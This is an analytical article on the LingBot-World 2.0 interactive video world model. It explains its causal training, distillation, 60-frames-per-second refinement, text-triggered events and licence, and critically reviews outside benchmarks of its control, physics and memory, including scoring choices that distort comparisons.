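Robbyant made version 1 causal only in post-training, after the network had learned to use later frames. Gao and colleagues instead trained version 2.0 to work forwards in time from pre-training onwards. They didn't start from random weights, since they describe a "transition from bidirectional to autoregressive generation" and built their code on Wan2.2. But the model learned camera control and text events while it was already learning to work without later frames.

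They write the task as a product of probabilities, one for each frame:

p_θ( x_{1:T} | a_{1:T} ) = ∏_t p_θ( x_t | x_{<t}, a_{≤t} )

Here x_{1:T} is the whole video and a_{1:T} is the user's inputs during it. The frame at time t depends on the earlier frames, x_{<t}, and on the inputs up to and including time t, a_{≤t}.

"Causal" describes only the order of the frames. The formula above is statistical, and a model can satisfy it by learning that broken glass usually follows a gunshot, without learning that the shot is the cause. 樊 (2026), in *AI 开服了*, a hands-on report for the Chinese outlet 硅星人, gives this example as a limitation of older models and contrasts the new one with them. 爱范儿 goes further and describes the new model as running a kind of physics engine, but Gao and colleagues describe no such component. They say the model learns from pixels, with no explicit notion of geometry or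 collision, and that characters sometimes pass through one another.

### The mixed attention mask

The training begins with teacher forcing, which means predicting each part of a recorded video from the true recording of what came before. With the same three courtyard chunks as before (screens, statue and doors), the program supplies a clean copy and a noisy copy of each chunk, and the network has to denoise the noisy ones. The mask controls what each noisy chunk can draw on:

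| | Clean screens | Clean statue | Clean doors | Noisy chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noisy screens** | no | no | no | only itself |
| **Noisy statue** | yes | no | no | only itself |
| **Noisy doors** | yes | yes | no | only itself |

The network can't use the clean doors when denoising the noisy ones, because the clean doors are the output it is being trained to produce. One pass trains the network on all three chunks, each with the history it would have at that point in a live session.

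Gao and colleagues found that with this method, the model relied more on the history as it grew longer, instead of predicting what came next, and picture quality fell. This is likely because consecutive chunks look so similar. If the camera moves slowly past a column, copying the column from the previous chunk gives a small error, so the network learns little about drawing columns.

To fix this, the team adds a second block to the mask, in which all the noisy frames can use information from one another in both directions, as they did in the original video generator. The block presumably has no clean history to copy from, so the network has to construct the column out of noise. The same weights handle both kinds of example. The bidirectional ones maintain the network's ability to draw, while the causal ones teach it to continue a video. The team also says that the block helps the model adapt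 to videos of different lengths. They call the combination a Mixture of Bidirectional and Autoregressive (MoBA) attention mask. Robbyant's press release expands the same initials as "Mask of Bidirectional Attention", which leaves out the causal half.

The explanation is plausible, but Gao and colleagues publish no comparison with a model trained without the extra block. They also credit the pre-trained model's stability to "anti-drift training" that discourages it from compounding its own errors. But the pre-training they describe uses clean recorded history, so the model wouldn't encounter its own errors. Either the mask has this effect indirectly or their report leaves out part of the method.

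### A separate prompt for each chunk

Version 1's published commands accept one text prompt for the whole video. In version 2.0, every chunk can have its own. For a walk through the courtyard, the prompts might be:

- Background: a stone courtyard with red doors.
- Chunk 1: a knight walks towards the doors.
- Chunk 2: the knight draws a bow.
- Chunk 3: snow begins to fall.

When the model generates chunk 2, it can use the background and the first two chunk prompts, but not the one about snow. With a single caption for the whole clip, it could start the snowfall early or learn to depend on information that a live player hasn't yet supplied. Only the bidirectional block receives a global caption of all the events, because its frames can already use the whole clip.

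This method requires captions with accurate timing. For each chunk, the annotation system separately tracks whether the subject is visible, how it moves, what it interacts with, how the surroundings change and what stays still. A bow shot and a change in the weather rarely begin at the same moment, so a single set of boundaries would blur their timing. If the footage includes recorded controls, they help the system locate brief actions, such as a jump, that it might miss when it samples only a few frames. The system then removes any wording from the captions that reveals what happens later.

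The footage comes from the team's own first-person recordings, from games and Unreal Engine, and from the web. Games supply precisely timed attacks, jumps, driving and flying, and the first-person videos show how people handle real objects. As in January, Robbyant doesn't publish the number of hours.

### Two stages of distillation

The pre-trained model still needs many denoising steps per chunk. To reduce them, Gao and colleagues first use consistency distillation, an intermediate stage that Robbyant's January report didn't describe.

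A diffusion model can follow a fixed path from a particular sample of noise to a particular video. Every point on that path leads to the same statue, so a student should predict the same clean statue from any of them. Training compares two neighbouring points:

L_CD = E[ d( G_θ(x_t, t | c), G_θ⁻(x̃_{t−Δt}, t − Δt | c) ) ]

The student G_θ makes a prediction from the noisy frame x_t. The teacher then takes a small step along the path to a slightly cleaner frame, x̃_{t−Δt}, and a second copy of the student, G_θ⁻, makes a prediction from that frame. This copy's weights are a running average of the student's past weights, which gives the student a steadier target. The distance between the two predictions is d, and c stands for the earlier frames, the camera and the prompts.

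Suppose the noise level is 0.80 and the teacher's step reduces it to 0.75. Training pulls the student's guess at 0.80 towards the guess at 0.75. It likewise pulls the guess at 0.75 towards the guess at 0.70, and so on down to nearly clean video, where the answer is easy to guess. The student can eventually jump from heavy noise to a clean picture. This also avoids the blurred average of two possible statues that squared error tends to produce, because each sample of noise leads to only one statue.

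The student still loses some detail and drifts over long sessions, so the team follows this stage with distribution matching distillation, which Robbyant also used for version 1. They apply it to long videos generated by the student. The score networks now use only the past, the current camera position and the prompts so far, whereas Base could use the end of a clip to judge its start. The team doesn't mention the adversarial loss that Robbyant used to sharpen version 1's pictures.

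### What 60 frames per second means

In January, LingBot-World-Fast ran at 480p and 16 frames per second. Robbyant advertises 720p and 60 frames per second for version 2.0, but the world model doesn't generate all of those frames.

After decoding, Gao and colleagues pass the video through a separate program they call a refiner. It enlarges and sharpens each frame, then generates extra frames between the existing ones. Gao and colleagues don't give the frame rate or the resolution before refinement. The example commands in Robbyant's *lingbot-world-v2* (2026), the guide to the code, generate video at 480 by 832 pixels. In its guide to running the model, SGLang advises users to turn off frame interpolation when measuring "true generated FPS".

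The share of synthesised frames depends on the missing base rate:

| Possible base rate | Synthesised frames at 60 frames per second |
|---|---|
| 15 per second | 3 out of 4 |
| 20 per second | 2 out of 3 |
| 30 per second | 1 out of 2 |

If the model still worked at 480p and about 16 frames per second, it would generate about 6.4 million pixels per second, and the refiner would raise that to 55.3 million. This kind of arrangement looks likely because Reactor, a platform for running video models online, lists the first LingBot-World at 16 frames per second and 1,664 by 960 pixels, exactly twice the width and height of Robbyant's 480p format. That listing doesn't establish the base frame rate of version 2.0, which Robbyant hasn't published.

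Interpolated frames make a pan across the courtyard look much smoother at 60 frames per second than at 16, but they don't make the world respond sooner. The refiner has to wait for the next generated frame before it can fill the gap, and the model still reads the controls between chunks. *WorldRoamBench* tested version 2.0 with chunks of 16 frames. At a base rate of 16 frames per second, each chunk would last a second, however many frames appeared on the screen.

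Robbyant worked separately on reducing the delay. Its system decodes frames on dedicated processors while the model generates the next ones, and sends each frame to the player without waiting for the whole chunk to be decoded. Gao and colleagues give no measured latency. Robbyant doesn't plan to publish its deployment code, so outsiders can add their own upscaling and interpolation software but can't check how Robbyant's full system reaches 60 frames per second.

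### Swords, snow and suggested events

In Robbyant's interface, WASD moves the character and IJKL turns the view. The space bar makes the character jump, and P makes it glide. U and O trigger actions that suit the scene, such as a sword blow or a shot, while F and G change the surroundings. Players can assign their own events to the number keys. In one example, the player controls an eagle above the clouds and has assigned a steep dive, a storm and a sharp turn.

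The video model itself accepts only two kinds of input, camera positions and text. When a player presses U for a sword attack, the system turns the chosen event into a prompt for the next chunk, and the model draws what the prompt describes rather than running a built-in attack. This makes the range of actions very broad, because the developers don't need a new control for every weapon. But there are no fixed rules for what a blow does, so an enemy might fall after one hit, after five, or not at all.

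In their comparison table, Gao and colleagues rate the new model's "semantic interaction" as "infinite" and Genie 3's as "few". They don't report how many text requests the model carries out correctly, only that users can enter an unlimited number. They rate version 1 as "none", although in January Robbyant had advertised text-triggered events. PyTorchKR's *LingBot-World 2.0* (2026), an introduction from the Korean PyTorch community, cautions that Gao and colleagues made the table themselves and chose categories that match their model's strengths.

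A vision-language model examines the current picture and suggests events that could plausibly happen next. In a second mode, it picks out objects such as a door or a football, and a tracking program based on the Segment Anything Model follows them across the screen. The player selects an object and an action, and the vision-language model works out the result. For a closed door, it might prompt the video model to show the door swinging open.

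This is a sensible response to the January problem of acting on one particular object, but it may only partly solve it. The tracking program can record which of five identical cups the player clicked, but according to the authors, the video model receives a written description. If that description doesn't single out one cup, the hand may still pick up the wrong one.

### The director and the pilot

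Robbyant calls this surrounding software an "agentic harness", by analogy with the tools that let a language model work as a programming assistant. Gao and colleagues describe its two parts in incompatible ways:

| | Director | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| In the introduction | An agent that adds events and objects to the world | An agent that examines the scene and decides what the character does next |
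| In the method section | The vision-language model, which proposes events and reasons about their results | The video generator, which draws them |

The difference matters for the claim that the world can play itself. A pilot of the first kind could notice an enemy, decide to attack and pursue a goal while the user watched. The video generator draws an attack that the player or the vision-language model has already chosen, and makes no such plans itself.

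Robbyant's press release uses the first description, and an article by 爱范儿 gives both. The method section is the better guide to the system because it explains how information passes between the parts. It describes one model that proposes events and another that turns them into video. It doesn't include a separate planner for the character or a test in which the system completes a task by itself.

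The multiplayer feature is even harder to assess. In the press release, Robbyant promises that several people can explore "a single persistent world". Gao and colleagues mention the interface in their abstract but don't explain it in the body of the report. The model needs few changes if all the players share one picture and take turns influencing it, but if each player has a separate view, the model has to make those views agree. For example, two people on opposite sides of the courtyard should see the front and back of the same statue, and if one knocks it over, it should fall in both views.

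### One hour, twenty scenes

The evidence for "infinite" worlds is a single uninterrupted session of about an hour. Gao and colleagues show frames sampled from 60 minutes of it, spread across 20 scenarios, and report no perceptible loss of quality. The session is six times as long as the January video and far longer than anything Google has reported for Genie 3. At 16 generated frames per second, an hour would contain 57,600 frames, each dependent on earlier ones, so the steady brightening described earlier would have turned the screen white long before the end.

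The session shows that the model can run for an hour without the picture collapsing. One session can't confirm that this stability is "a structural property" and not the result of a favourable clip, as the report says it does, because the session may itself be a favourable clip. Robbyant doesn't say how many sessions it tried, and it published no quality scores for different points in the hour. The report refers to "aggregate benchmark numbers" but contains none, so it has even less measurement than the January report, which had the six VBench scores.

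The 20 scenarios also make the test easier in one respect. Each scenario lasted three minutes if they were all equally long. Once the scene changes from a courtyard to a desert, viewers can no longer notice that the courtyard had lost a column. Faults in colour or sharpness could still carry over, so the session is better evidence about picture quality than about the stability of any one place.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that over very long sessions, characters can subtly change in appearance and the art style may gradually shift, although Robbyant's press release describes the result as "zero quality drift". They call long-term memory the most fundamental limitation. When the player returns to a place that has left the context window, the model tends to regenerate it, and the world is "persistent in appearance but not in identity". 樊 gives the example of a door the player opened earlier.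 On the next visit, the model may draw a similar area without any record that the door had been open.

The model keeps only a limited history, which lets it run indefinitely but also makes it forget places. Robbyant's live system keeps the past frames it ranks as most relevant to the current controls and drops the others. Robbyant doesn't explain how the ranking works. The public commands instead use a fixed window set to 18. If the unit is latent frames, the window covers about four and a half seconds at 16 frames per second.

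### What journalists found

爱范儿 tested an early internal build at Robbyant's office before the release. A world based on a picture from the game *Assassin's Creed Origins* started in about two seconds, and the character could walk forward and swing a flaming blade at the same time. The reviewers then explored the Backrooms, a fictional maze of empty rooms from internet horror stories, for more than ten minutes, and stopped only because they had other things to test. This is useful support for the claim of long sessions, since someone was playing, but it covers only about ten minutes.

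The same reviewers also ran into the memory problem when they walked a dog backwards to where it had just been and found a wall that hadn't existed before. They attribute this to settings that limited the test build to a few seconds of spatial consistency in exchange for a faster response. Robbyant told them that the public version would let users adjust the cache. But Skywork had found with Matrix-Game 2.0 that a longer cache, which stores more frames, made visual errors appear sooner.

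In a shooting scene, the character's pistol turned into an automatic rifle after a while, and the character reloaded it. 爱范儿 enjoyed the surprise, but it would be less welcome in a game where the player had chosen the pistol. It is a small example of the model failing to keep an object the same over time.

Fan rode a horse through a medieval valley, fought with guns and magic, and triggered an event that filled the sky above a market street with Van Gogh-style swirls. She then entered a vegetable shop, a fruit shop and an expensive shopping centre, and found the transitions smooth and the lighting and shelves consistent. These were all new places, so the walk didn't test whether the first shop would be the same on a second visit. She also noticed that the horse's hooves didn't meet the ground convincingly and that magical explosions didn't always affect their surroundings.

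Both reports are impressions from about a day around the launch, and neither includes a count of failed attempts. 爱范儿 found adding events to a running world the most entertaining part. Both reports suggest that version 2.0 is better suited to wandering and improvisation than to a game with a map, an inventory and consequences.

### Checkpoints and a stricter licence

The public could try hosted versions on launch day, through Reactor on the web and Ant Group's LingGuang app in China. On the model's download page, Gao and colleagues warned that some functions were missing from both. In its press release, Robbyant also referred to the open-source release of the pre-trained model, but the only checkpoint available in July was the fast one. The others followed nine weeks later, according to Robbyant:

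| Checkpoint | Parameters | Release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-fast | 14 billion | 9 July 2026 | Live generation |
| Causal-pretrain | 14 billion | 10 September 2026 | Slower causal model, the teacher for distillation |
| Bidirectional | 14 billion | 10 September 2026 | Generation with attention in both directions |
| Causal-fast | 1.3 billion | 10 September 2026 | Live generation on less hardware |

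The September release includes the small model but not the pre-trained version of it that Robbyant had listed in July. Other researchers can distil their own fast versions from the slower 14-billion-parameter model. With version 1, they had to start with a bidirectional model and repeat the conversion to causal attention.

Version 2.0 has a more restrictive licence than version 1. Version 1 uses Apache 2.0, which permits commercial products. Version 2.0 uses Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0, which lets people share and adapt the model for non-commercial purposes if they credit Robbyant. Any adaptation they publish must carry the same terms. Robbyant still calls this open source, although the usual definition requires a licence to allow commercial use. A studio can sell a game built on version 1 but would need separate permission to sell one built on version 2.0.

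In July, 爱范儿 reported that the 1.3-billion-parameter model would come with a licence for commercial use. Robbyant's guide, which covers both sizes, lists the non-commercial licence for the whole project, with no exception for the smaller model.

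## Outside tests of control, image quality and physics

From May 2026, other research groups tested how well LingBot-World follows controls and compared it with closed models. They found that it follows camera commands more closely than Genie 3 does but is much worse at stopping at walls. Robbyant's own January measurements didn't cover control or include any closed model.

### Short clips in May and June

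In May, *WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models. Each of its 289 test cases has a starting picture, a description of the setting and a series of requests, 3.7 on average. A request may be to walk forward, make the character jump, bring in a helicopter or switch to the view from its cockpit. Models that take only camera paths can't receive most of these, so the comparison of all 20 uses 158 navigation-only cases. The team wrote each movement as text, a camera path and key presses, and gave each model the form it normally takes.

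LingBot-World had the highest overall consistency score, 89.9 out of 100. Consistency here means that the scene's geometry, the look of its objects and the viewpoint stay stable as the camera moves. LingBot-World also had the best physics score of the camera-controlled models, 71.2.

Both results come from short videos. *WorldRoamBench*, in its comparison of benchmarks, lists them as about five to ten seconds long, which is too short to show much drift. Ying and colleagues also found that physics scores correlated with rendering quality, not with control. A model can therefore score well on physics with clean, plausible-looking clips, even if it would fail a test that steers the camera straight at a wall.

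In June, DreamX-World's developers scored LingBot-World at 67.43 on 30-second rollouts and their own rival model at 70.41. A three-point lead in a developer's own comparison isn't strong evidence that DreamX-World is better.

### Up to a minute of steering

The most detailed outside test is *WorldRoamBench*, which appeared in June and by September had grown to 1,006 cases and 12 models. The cases last up to 60 seconds, and 476 of them show a character from behind or from the side. The testers ran the fast, 14-billion-parameter checkpoints of both LingBot-World versions, so the scores apply to models that people could steer live, given enough hardware.

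For the control tests, the team chose starting pictures with plenty of open space and paired each one with nine sequences of commands. Each sequence lasts 15, 30 or 60 seconds, with zero, one or two changes of key. In a 60-second sequence with two changes, for example, the player might walk forward for 20 seconds, look left for 20 and look right for 20.

The testers sent these commands to the models in different ways. For Genie 3, a script pressed keys in the web app, and the testers later trimmed the loading time from the downloaded video. For LingBot-World, they converted each key into camera positions. In version 1, holding a look key turned the camera by 0.75 degrees per frame, or 12 degrees per second at 16 frames per second.

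This arrangement probably helps LingBot-World, which received the kind of input it was trained on (exact camera positions) and had no time limit for generating each frame. Genie 3 had to interpret key presses live over an internet connection.

### Reading key presses from a video

A finished video contains no record of the keys, so the testers worked backwards from the camera's movement. They estimated the camera's path with MegaSaM, the program Robbyant had used to label its training videos, combined with a newer depth estimator. They then converted the movement over every four frames into keys:

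- If the camera moved less than a set distance, no movement key counts as pressed.
- If it moved further, each direction within 60 degrees of its path counts. A camera that moves two units forward and one to the right is 27 degrees from straight ahead and 63 degrees from due right, so the result is W alone. If it moves equally far in both directions, the result is W and D.
- If it turned by more than one degree, the matching look key counts as well.

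Strict accuracy is the share of frames in which the decoded keys match the command exactly. Partial accuracy requires only one key in common. The third measure compares the shape of the whole path with an ideal one:

path score = 1 − (position error + rotation error) / 2

The position error is a fraction of the distance travelled, and the rotation error is a fraction of the total turn, or of 10 degrees if the camera turned less than that. In the testers' example, the camera moves forward 6.6 units, strays from a straight line by 0.09 units on average and points 0.41 degrees off course. The position error is therefore 0.014 and the rotation error 0.041, which gives a path score of about 0.97. The action score is the average of all three measures.

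Paths are hard to compare directly because one model may move the camera twice as far as another for the same key press. The method therefore gives the ideal path the same length as the model's own, so that only direction and shape affect the score. As a result, a camera that moves forward slowly can score as well as one that moves quickly.

The decoding is also generous because the testers try four minimum distances for each video and keep the one that best matches the commands. All the models benefit from this, so it affects their scores more than their rankings, and an accuracy of 90% doesn't mean that a player would be satisfied with nine frames out of ten.

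Some apparent mistakes also come from the measurement. The team tried six programs for estimating the camera's path and chose the best thresholds for every video. Average accuracy across the models still ranged from 69% to 80%, depending on the program.

### First-person scores

The overall score is a plain average of the scores for action, visual quality, physics and memory. In first-person view, Genie 3 scored 70.32, LingBot-World 2.0 scored 63.90 and version 1 scored 58.77. NVIDIA's Lyra 2.0, another open model, came second overall, ahead of LingBot-World 2.0.

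Version 1 beat Genie 3 on action, by 90.78 to 76.31. Part of the gap arose because Genie 3 often turned the camera when the testers pressed A or D to step sideways. This is a problem for a player who wants to sidestep, but Genie 3 was still responding to the key.

Version 1's lead on action gained it 3.6 points in the overall average, but it still finished 11.6 points behind. It lost points on physics and memory, where Genie 3 ranked first.

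The testers also give separate scores for each length of session. These are the results for version 1, with the same physics score used at every length:

| First-person score | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 91.55 | 90.83 | 89.98 |
| Visual quality | 72.95 | 69.87 | 65.01 |
| Overall | 63.36 | 58.94 | 53.10 |

Control hardly declined over a minute. This is a useful result for Robbyant, because a model could easily stop following the camera path as its image quality deteriorates. The overall score fell by ten points, mostly because of memory, and the gap between version 1 and the leading model grew from 9.7 points to 14.5.

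Version 2.0 was even steadier. It ranked fifth on action in the 15-second cases and first in the 60-second ones, where its movement included the requested one in 94.1% of frames. In cases with one change of key, partial accuracy was 97.2%, but strict accuracy, which requires the requested movement and no other, was 80.6%. Each command in these tests was a single key, so the difference must come from extra movement, such as sliding right while walking forward.

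These tests cover only walking and looking around, and the testers list the lack of richer actions as a limitation. The tests don't show whether version 2.0 carries out requests for a sword blow or a snowstorm, which were its main new features.

### Image quality over a minute

Unlike Robbyant's January scores, those in *WorldRoamBench* combine average quality with a measure of drift. The testers score every frame for technical quality and for beauty, then average the scores over three-second windows that start one second apart:

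drift = (best window − worst window) / best window

Suppose the courtyard scores 0.68 in its best window and 0.51 in its worst. The drift is (0.68 − 0.51) / 0.68, or 25%. It would still be 25% if the worst window came in the middle and the picture then recovered, but comparing only the start and end would not show that drop.

The visual score is the average of the two quality scores and the two stability scores, where stability is 1 minus drift. Version 1 scored above the average of the 12 models at every length, though its score fell by 10.9% between the 15-second and 60-second cases. Genie 3's score fell by 5.3%, the smallest drop of any model, and its rank rose from tenth in the short cases to fifth in the long ones.

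Some of the decline comes from the formula. A 15-second video has 13 windows and a 60-second one has 58, and the gap between the best and worst windows will usually be larger among 58 than among 13, even if quality only varies at random. This affects every model, so comparing models is more informative than the size of any one model's decline.

How LingBot-World compares with HY-World 1.5 depends on the length of the video. In the June version of the benchmark, which mostly used clips of 300 to 400 frames, HY-World 1.5 had the least drift of the ten models in first-person view. Its drift scores were 14% for beauty and 16% for technical quality, compared with 23% on both for LingBot-World. But in the later tests, HY-World 1.5 lost 21.2% of its visual score between 15 and 60 seconds, about twice as much as LingBot-World. This supports Robbyant's claim that its model handles long videos better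 than HY-World 1.5 does, at least up to a minute, but it is little evidence about the ten-minute video.

### Walking through walls

The physics score has three parts: mechanics (collisions, solid obstacles, soft surfaces and gravity), optics (reflections and shadows), and whether the scene keeps its shape as the camera moves. In first-person view, version 1 scored 3.8 on mechanics and Genie 3 scored 61.5.

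A simple case shows how a model can be obedient and still fail this test. Suppose a player holds W for 60 seconds and reaches a wall after 20. One model stops there, and another carries on through the wall:

| | Stops at the wall | Walks through it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 33% | 100% |
| Partial accuracy | 33% | 100% |
| Path score | about 100% | about 100% |
| Action score | about 56% | about 100% |
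| Mechanics | pass | fail |

After the 20th second, the first model's camera has stopped but the command is still W, so those frames count as errors. Its path score doesn't drop, because the ideal path is only as long as the distance the camera moved. The second model gets full marks for control because the wall had no effect.

The testers knew about this conflict, so they set the control tests in open space and used separate cases for physics, but they couldn't remove it entirely. In one control test, Happy Oyster, Alibaba's closed world model, generated a new obstacle in the character's way. The character got stuck against it, and the model lost points because the character didn't move.

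The control format probably makes the problem worse for LingBot-World. A key press is a request to move, which a wall can block, but a camera path specifies where the camera should be in each frame. When the testers converted a long press of W into camera positions, some were beyond the wall. The first-person test checked whether the obstacle had stopped or diverted the camera, so a model that followed its input exactly would fail.

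LingBot-World's training probably didn't teach it to block such a path. Robbyant checked its Unreal Engine paths for collisions before rendering them. In its game recordings, the game stopped the player at walls, so the recorded camera positions stopped there too. The training videos would therefore rarely have shown the camera staying on one side of a wall when the requested position was on the other. Developers who want solid walls may have to stop the camera path themselves, but they can't get the walls' locations from the model.

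The size of the gap also depends on a small number of cases. Scores of 3.8 and 61.5 match one pass and 16 passes out of 26. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a difference, but one more pass would have doubled LingBot-World's score.

The scores also depend on the scoring method. In June, LingBot-World scored 25.0 on mechanics and Genie 3 scored 64.3. The testers later based the first-person check mainly on the camera's path, which may explain why only LingBot-World's score fell so far. A vision-language model does some of the judging. On 100 sample videos, its mechanics verdicts matched the majority of 20 human experts 73.2% of the time, and the team had used those same videos to improve the model's instructions.

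Walls aren't reliably solid in Genie 3 either. The testers found that the camera passed through them more often when the view showed only the scene than when it included a held object, such as a cup or a weapon. In games, a visible weapon usually means that the player has a body and can't pass through walls, while a free-floating camera often can. Genie 3 may have learned this association instead of a general rule about solid objects.

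LingBot-World's results are consistent with the same idea. In the June tests, the model scored 60.7 on mechanics when a character was visible and 25.0 in first-person view. The tests for the two views used different cases and checks, so the visible character may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Losing the character

In third-person view, a model also has to keep the character on the screen. The June version of *WorldRoamBench* gives these scores:

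| Third-person score | Happy Oyster | Genie 3 | LingBot-World | HY-World 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81.67 | 77.68 | 83.99 | 90.16 |
| Visual quality | 71.93 | 73.60 | 74.10 | 76.23 |
| Physics | 57.10 | 65.15 | 57.65 | 56.80 |
| Control rate | 84.43 | 77.36 | 45.75 | 21.23 |
| Overall | 60.24 | 57.04 | 32.19 | 15.75 |

The control rate is the percentage of videos in which the model kept a controllable character. The testers average the scores for action, visual quality, physics and memory, then multiply that average by the control rate. LingBot-World has an average of 70.36 and a control rate of 45.75%, which gives a score of 32.19.

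HY-World 1.5 led the four models before the multiplication, when all were within four points of one another, but came last afterwards. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the control rate.

In the later version of the benchmark, a tracking program draws a box around the character every 20 frames. It divides the area that two consecutive boxes share by the total area they cover. The result must be at least 0.4 in 90% of the comparisons. If a box 100 pixels wide moves 30 pixels sideways, the result is 70 / 130, or 0.54, which passes. A move of 50 pixels gives 50 / 150, or 0.33, which fails.

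This test catches characters that vanish, jump across the screen or suddenly change size, but it doesn't check whether they walked in the requested direction. It is also somewhat stricter for models with a low frame rate, because the character has more time to move in 20 frames, which last 1.25 seconds in LingBot-World and 0.83 seconds in Happy Oyster. But HY-World 1.5 has the same frame rate as Happy Oyster and still did badly, so frame rate can't be the main cause.

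A more likely reason is that LingBot-World has no setting for third-person view. It has to infer from the starting picture that the person in the middle is the player's character and should stay in front of the camera. When the camera path leads forward, the camera may instead approach the person and move past them.

With more cases, the control rate was 35.50% for version 1 and 53.78% for version 2.0, compared with 83.82% for Genie 3 and 96.43% for Happy Oyster. The overall score can't exceed the control rate, so version 2.0 could not have scored above 54. Someone playing as a visible character would therefore notice a much larger gap between LingBot-World and the closed models than someone exploring in first person.

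### One model, two accuracy scores

In July, *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (2026) introduced ABot-World-0, a smaller model from Alibaba's mapping division, Amap. The paper's comparison table gives LingBot-World a strict accuracy of 0.3235 on *WorldRoamBench*, while the September version of the benchmark gives 91.17%. The first figure would mean that LingBot-World follows about a third of its commands, and the second that it follows about nine out of ten.

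The lower figure turns out to be a third-person score multiplied by the control rate. In June, LingBot-World's strict accuracy in third-person view was 70.71% and its control rate was 45.75%:

0.7071 × 0.4575 = 0.3235

The same calculation reproduces all seven of LingBot-World's scores in the table, including picture quality and mechanics. It also reproduces all seven scores for each of Genie 3, Happy Oyster and HY-World 1.5, so coincidence is implausible. The benchmark multiplies only the overall score by the control rate, but the ABot-World-0 team multiplied every component. The team doesn't mention the multiplication or label the table as third-person.

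The difference of 59 percentage points therefore has three parts:

| Source of the score | View | Multiplied by control rate | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, September | First-person | no | 91.17% |
| Benchmark, June | First-person | no | 88.32% |
| Benchmark, June | Third-person | no | 70.71% |
| ABot-World-0 table, July | Third-person | yes | 32.35% |

The revision of the benchmark accounts for about 3 points of the gap, the change of view for 18 and the multiplication for 38. LingBot-World is less accurate with a character on the screen, but most of the gap comes from counting the loss of the character as a failure to follow the keys.

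This also changes the comparison with ABot-World-0, which has a strict accuracy of 0.5266 in the same table. If its developers treated their own scores in the same way, its control rate must be at least 72.9%, because its partial accuracy is 0.7290 after the multiplication and can't have been above 1 before it. Its strict accuracy before the multiplication would then be at most 0.5266 / 0.7290, or 72.2%, which is only 1.5 points above LingBot-World's 70.71%. ABot-World-0 was evidently better at keeping the character in view, but the table doesn't show that it followed the keys more accurately.

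### Who ran the tests

Most of *WorldRoamBench*'s developers work at Amap, a division of Alibaba, and the rest are at three Chinese universities. Alibaba also makes Happy Oyster, one of the closed models in the comparison, and Qwen3-VL-Plus, the vision-language model that helps judge physics. All five members of ABot-World-0's benchmark team helped design *WorldRoamBench*, then used it to promote their division's model.

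Alibaba has mixed interests, because it is an affiliate of Ant Group, Robbyant's parent company, and LingBot-World is built on Alibaba's Wan2.2. The published results are also not all favorable to Alibaba. Google's Genie 3 came first in first-person view, and in the September version Happy Oyster had the lowest visual score of the five models tested in third person.

Multiplying the third-person scores by the control rate helped Alibaba more than any other scoring choice. Without it, Happy Oyster would have come third of four in June instead of first. The rule is reasonable because a game is of little use if the character disappears, but a different penalty could have produced a different winner. The first-person control scores depend less on such choices because they come from measured camera movement, and on those an affiliate's model scored higher than Happy Oyster.

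Ying and colleagues have less obvious ties to the models discussed here. They work at Fudan University and on the LongCat team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that develops its own AI models. They published their code and test cases, so anyone can repeat the test.

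## Outside tests of memory

A player who turns away from the courtyard's red doors and back again expects to see the same doors. Robbyant's January report called the ability to keep a scene consistent in this way long-term memory, and presented it as one of the model's strengths. Three outside groups have since tested it. In their tests, both versions of LingBot-World often redraw a place differently when the camera returns, and several rival models do better.

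### How a control error can look like forgetting

The obvious test of memory is to send the camera out and back along the same path, then compare the first frame with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. MIND, an earlier benchmark, works this way, but the method is reliable only if the model moves the camera equally far in both directions.

Suppose the player turns 90 degrees left and then 90 degrees right, but the model turns the view back only 70 degrees. In a picture 832 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, doors that should be in the centre again would be about 151 pixels to the right. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would show a large change even if the model had reproduced every stud on the doors correctly.

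To address this, *WorldRoamBench* estimates the camera's path and chooses the return frame that best matches each earlier view. This helped but did not solve the problem. In the paper's examples of scenes that had visibly stayed the same, the structural similarity of the paired frames was at most 0.554, where 1 means identical. Sometimes no return frame matches, for example when a model moves the camera ten metres forward but only seven metres back, so it never reaches its starting point.

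A good control score doesn't rule this out, because the benchmark's path score measures direction and shape rather than distance. A path that goes ten metres out and only seven back could get full marks.

### How a still camera can look like memory

The opposite problem arises when a model hardly moves the camera. The last frame then looks like the first because the doors never left the picture.

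Ying and colleagues measured how much this matters in WBench, their benchmark of short clips. For routes that return to the start, their spatial consistency score measures how similar the opening frame looks to the late frame whose camera position best matches it. A second version, gated spatial consistency, also compares the opening frame with frames from the middle of the clip. The score goes down if even the least similar of these middle frames looks much like the opening, because the camera has then barely moved.

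| | Spatial consistency | Gated spatial consistency | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World | 92.7 | 67.1 | 25.6 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 90.6 | 84.9 | 5.7 |
| Genie 3 | 79.9 | 78.4 | 1.5 |
| Average of five camera-controlled models | 84.5 | 69.2 | 15.3 |

The correction moved LingBot-World from well ahead of Genie 3 to well behind it. This drop fits another result from the same test, where only 66.2% of LingBot-World's clips had clear motion, compared with 92.4% of Genie 3's. The uncorrected score of 92.7 also counts towards the overall consistency score of 89.9 that put LingBot-World first among the 20 models.

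The gated score still compares single frames from short clips. It can detect when the camera doesn't move, but it doesn't measure how well a model remembers a place after a long walk.

### Rebuilding the place as two clouds of points

*WorldRoamBench* avoids matching individual frames by comparing everything the camera saw on the way out with everything it saw on the way back. Each route reverses itself, for example by walking forward, looking left, looking right and walking backward. The program then works in four steps:

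1. It estimates the model's actual movements from the video and splits the video where the return begins, which may be earlier or later than the commands specified.
2. It estimates the depth of each frame and turns each half of the video into a point cloud, a set of points in 3D space that lie on visible surfaces. It leaves out sky, water and reflective surfaces, whose depth is hard to estimate.
3. It shifts and rotates the return cloud to line up with the outward one, so that a small error in the estimated camera path doesn't count as forgetting.
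4. It measures the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, then repeats the measurement in the opposite direction.

Even a perfectly remembered courtyard wouldn't give a distance of zero, because the two clouds sample different spots on the same wall. To allow for this, the program randomly splits each cloud into two halves and measures how far apart they are. This distance, σ, is the smallest difference it can expect to detect. The two scores are:

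retention = min(1, σ(old) / distance from old points to new points)

anti-hallucination = min(1, σ(new) / distance from new points to old points)

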